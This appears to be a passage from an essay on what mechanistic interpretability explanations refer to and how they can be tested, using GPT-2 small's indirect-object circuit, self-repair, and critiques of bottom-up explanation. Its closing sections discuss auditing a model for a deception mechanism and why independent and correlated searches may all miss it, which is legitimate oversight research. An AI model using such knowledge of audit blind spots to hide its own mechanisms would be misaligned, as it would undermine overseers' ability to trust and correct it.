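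One way to choose among descriptions is to prefer the shortest. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) turns this into a method for rewriting a network in a more compressed form. If the code used to measure length ranks the parts by how hard they are to interpret, a shorter form also gives a more concise explanation. If no shorter form exists, the parts have no simpler interpretation. This defines failure, but no general procedure can establish that a description is the shortest possible, so in practice researchers can only report that they haven't found a shorter one.

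### A tool for prediction and control

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the correct one. Williams and colleagues want researchers to judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, not by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. They still require an explanation to identify causes, so not every useful story is acceptable.

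Someone who judges an explanation only by its usefulness would call the claim about heads adequate or inadequate for a purpose, and would give it up when it failed at that purpose. The claim is adequate for predicting the model's choice in ordinary sentences, but not for stopping the behaviour by deleting the name mover heads.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on the concepts people already have and on what they want to do. For example, a crude intervention needs a less precise explanation than a guarantee about a safety-critical system does. But they think that once someone has chosen a level of precision and a way to measure it, the network determines whether an explanation matches.

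Explanations that work for the wrong reason are the main problem for the purely practical view. One example is the direction Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP layer that probably doesn't carry the name's position. An engineer can use that direction to weaken the right answer, but will be misled if they use it to read off what the model has computed, and they can't detect the error from the intervention's success.

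### A distribution over circuits

If a circuit is a statistical estimate, as Méloux, Peyrard and Portet argue, an explanation could refer to a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single one. The probability that a head *h* belongs to the explanation would be

*P*(*h*) = sum of *P*(*C*) over every circuit *C* that contains *h*.

Such an explanation is true if its probabilities are right. For example, an explanation that gives a head a probability of 0.95 is wrong if the head turns up in only 60 of the next 100 searches.

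A probability of 0.5 that the head matters can mean different things. Researchers may not know whether it matters, it may matter on every prompt of one kind and on none of another, or half of the reasonable search settings may miss it. More data would reduce the researchers' uncertainty but not the difference between prompts, which is a fact about the network that can't be read from the number alone. The distribution also depends on which prompts and settings researchers include and how often, and the weights don't determine that choice. It therefore describes the network and the method together. Its advantage is that it includes uncertainty and variation that a single circuit diagram leaves out.

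### The training that produced the behaviour

Simon and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms inside networks may be easiest to understand through the training that produced them, just as biologists make sense of organisms through evolution. Lillicrap and Kording also look to training to understand networks.

An explanation of this kind is true if the behaviour depends on the training as described. For example, GPT-2 small may have learned to avoid the repeated name because sentences of this form in its training text usually ended with the other name. If researchers removed those sentences, retrained the model and still found the behaviour, that explanation would be false.

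Suppose someone set every weight of GPT-2 small by hand and happened to choose the values that training produced. The resulting network would have the same heads doing the same things, though it was never trained. So training can explain why a mechanism exists, but a description of the mechanism doesn't refer to training, just as a description of how the heart pumps doesn't refer to the heart's evolution. An account of the training recipe that leaves out the random seed also covers many possible networks, which may work differently.

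### One claim with five meanings

| What the explanation refers to | Meaning of "these heads identify the indirect object" | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A part of the network | These heads carry out the steps described when the model runs | The heads' activations don't match the steps |
| A real pattern | Describing the model this way is shorter than listing what it does, with and without interventions | The exceptions take up as much space as the description saves |
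| A useful tool | Treating the heads this way gives good predictions and control for a stated purpose | The predictions or interventions fail at that purpose |
| A distribution over circuits | Searches over a stated range of prompts and settings find these heads with stated probabilities | New searches find them at different rates |
| The training process | Training on certain text led the network to develop these heads | The heads develop without that text |

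The backup heads affect each version differently. They don't refute the claim about a part, because the name mover heads still copy the name whenever the network is intact, but a list of parts that omits the backups is incomplete. The description of the pattern becomes longer. The claim fails as a tool for removing the behaviour, because the backups take over when the name mover heads are removed. The distribution changes only if the searches included removals. The account of training must also explain why a network would learn to replace parts that nobody removed during training.

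### Whether complex systems resist explanation from the bottom up

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against most of this research in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Systems with huge numbers of weakly connected parts have properties that appear only at a large scale, and scientists study those properties directly. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules.
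2. Large AI models are systems of this kind.
3. People can use an explanation only if it is short, perhaps a paragraph, while the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes.
4. So short a description has to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.
5. Researchers should therefore start from large-scale properties instead of neurons and circuits.

The comparison with the weather is compatible with mechanisms. Williams and colleagues answer the charge of reductionism by arguing that mechanisms exist at many levels and that the lower ones are no more real than the higher ones. A weather front, for example, has interacting parts that are larger than molecules. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. Those patterns are also internal causes of behaviour, so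 the two sides disagree partly about how large the parts should be. Larger parts have the same problems as smaller ones. The direction for factual answers in Gemma was a pattern of this kind, and it reversed during a conversation.

Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics and code specify a network completely, so theorists don't have to worry that their equations describe something other than the real object. Researchers who study the weather lack this advantage. For networks, the limit on prediction is the difficulty of understanding the equations. This answers worries about measurement, but not the worry about length.

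Hendrycks and Hiscott think that if a terabyte model could be compressed a billionfold into a kilobyte explanation, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller. For some behaviours they can. A few lines of trigonometry can replace Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, so a network's large size doesn't prove that its task needs a large network. Hendrycks and Hiscott are very probably right about whole language models. But few explanations cover a whole model, and an explanation of a single behaviour can be short without replacing anything. Simon and colleagues make a similar point about theory in general, that a map as detailed as the world would be of little use.

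The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. A good explanation can predict some of them, as Wang and colleagues did with sentences that repeat both names, but they had to think of that case first. A user can't tell from a short explanation how many such cases remain.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that the returns from more than a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent", which is too strong. Merullo and colleagues used their knowledge of one circuit to improve a model at another task, and Lindsey and colleagues changed one of Claude's predictions by swapping features. But Hendrycks and Hiscott do cite two fair examples. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, researchers took months to identify parts involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In BERT, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of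 sentence until researchers tried another dataset. Later studies of circuits and features found similar problems.

*The limited upside of interpretability* starts from computational irreducibility, the idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them. It argues that an advanced AI system acting in the world is probably like this, but it allows that coarse descriptions have a realistic chance of making robust predictions. If so, the argument from irreducibility concerns how much detail to expect, and a compact pattern could still be real.

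### Whether a behaviour belongs to particular parts

Another argument rests on self-repair. Philosophers of mind call a state multiply realisable if different physical arrangements can produce it, as when animals with very different nervous systems all feel pain. Some critics think that the behaviours of networks are like this, and that explanations in terms of parts therefore have limited value for safety. The reasoning goes as follows:

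1. To explain a behaviour by its parts, researchers attribute it to particular components and confirm this by intervening on them.
2. When McGrath and colleagues removed a layer that contributed a lot to the output, later layers typically restored about 70% of the original output.
3. The same behaviour can therefore come from different components.
4. So the behaviour doesn't belong to any particular components, and interventions can't reliably show what causes it.

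The experiment supports the claim that different components can produce the behaviour, but it doesn't follow that the model has no determinate mechanism. A hospital with a backup generator has two possible sources of power, but at any moment there is a fact about which one it is using. Similarly, there is a fact about which heads supply the name each time GPT-2 small runs.

Interventions can also reveal redundancy. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that were preparing to move. When neuroscientists briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover in time. One intervention alone would have been misleading, but comparing the two showed that either side could maintain the plan and restore the other.

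Redundancy does make complete explanations hard to produce. The 26 heads in the circuit for identifying indirect objects form about 67 million subsets, and removing each subset could in principle activate a different backup. The critics are right that an engineer who deletes the usual cause of a behaviour can't assume that the behaviour is gone. If new backups kept appearing, the explanation would keep growing, as the statistical account predicts. In the experiments so far, self-repair has usually been incomplete, which suggests that the number of backups is limited.

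Multiple realisability also gives researchers a reason to describe algorithms separately from components. Sun and Toneva's theory does this by distinguishing a network's circuits from its interpretation, and it allows many networks to share one interpretation. Under their theory, a change of components makes the circuit diagram inaccurate, but not necessarily the description of the algorithm.

### Why some researchers expect explanations to succeed

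Simon and colleagues remind sceptics that major sciences took decades to develop and that partial theories are already useful. For example, engineers can now use theory to tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. This is good evidence that people can understand training well enough to control some of it, but only indirect evidence about heads and features, since the theory Simon and colleagues expect would mostly describe overall statistics. They think mechanistic interpretability relies on four assumptions: features are directions, features and circuits are located in particular components, each matters for only a few inputs, and complex computations are built from simpler ones. They hope a theory of training will show when these assumptions hold, which leaves open that sometimes they don't. Nguyen is more cautious about theory and observes that most regularities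 found so far apply only in closely related settings, unlike the law of gravity, which covers both falling objects and the Moon.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that much depends on what they call explanatory optimism, the unproved conjecture that people could understand most or all of what matters in an intelligent system's behaviour, given good explanations and enough time. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument for it and ask others to prove or refute it. Even if it is false, a network could still have a determinate mechanism, but people couldn't grasp it.

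Hu and colleagues offer rules of inference instead of a prediction. They say researchers should ask how far a result depends on the way they measured it, and treat the choice of unit (neuron, head or feature) as a hypothesis. Researchers should also check that the network uses the information they find in it, and then work out what a component does, since showing that it matters is not enough. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song, but the song returns after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing stopped the song partly because it disturbed other regions. Finally, researchers should establish how the components depend on one another and which parts of the account hold under new conditions.

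The work on indirect objects follows most of these rules but does less well on new conditions, where the heads have held up better than the connections between them. The rules can't guarantee that any part of an explanation will hold up, but they let us say exactly which part has failed.

### What users of these methods can conclude

Suppose a probe detects from a model's activations that a statement is false. Someone who treats explanations as tools can rely on the probe for the kinds of text on which it has been accurate, but needs to test it again on other kinds. Claiming that the model itself represents falsehood also requires evidence that the model uses the information and that changing it misleads the model. If the claim is only that there is a real pattern, the label has to predict the activations, including on new text, and be shorter than a list of them. Someone who thinks in terms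 of distributions would train many probes on different samples and report how often they agree. The training data could help explain why the probe works, for instance if false statements in the data had a typical style.

Audits are harder because an auditor often wants to conclude that something, such as a mechanism for deception, is absent. If explanations refer to parts, this requires a complete search, which no current method can guarantee. If they refer to compact patterns, failing to find one is even weaker evidence of absence, because a pattern can be real before anyone has found it. An auditor who only needs a practical result can report that the model passed certain tests. Examining training can show whether deception was rewarded, but the model might have learned to deceive even if it wasn't.

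A distribution gives the auditor a number. If each search would find an existing mechanism with probability *p*, and the searches are independent, then the chance that all *n* of them miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each search has a probability *p* = 0.6 of finding a mechanism, the chance that five independent searches all miss it is about 1%. Auditors could estimate *p* by planting known mechanisms in test models. But searches that share a method tend to miss the same mechanisms, so they aren't independent, and the chance that they all miss could be close to 40%, however many times the auditor repeats the search.

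Steering requires the least from an explanation. If adding a direction to the activations makes a model more polite in the situations tested, people can use it in those situations without settling what the direction refers to. Concluding that the model normally uses that direction to control its politeness takes more evidence, because patching can also work through pathways that are usually inactive. A user who expects the effect to last through a long conversation or further training is assuming that some part or pattern stays the same, and has to test that separately.
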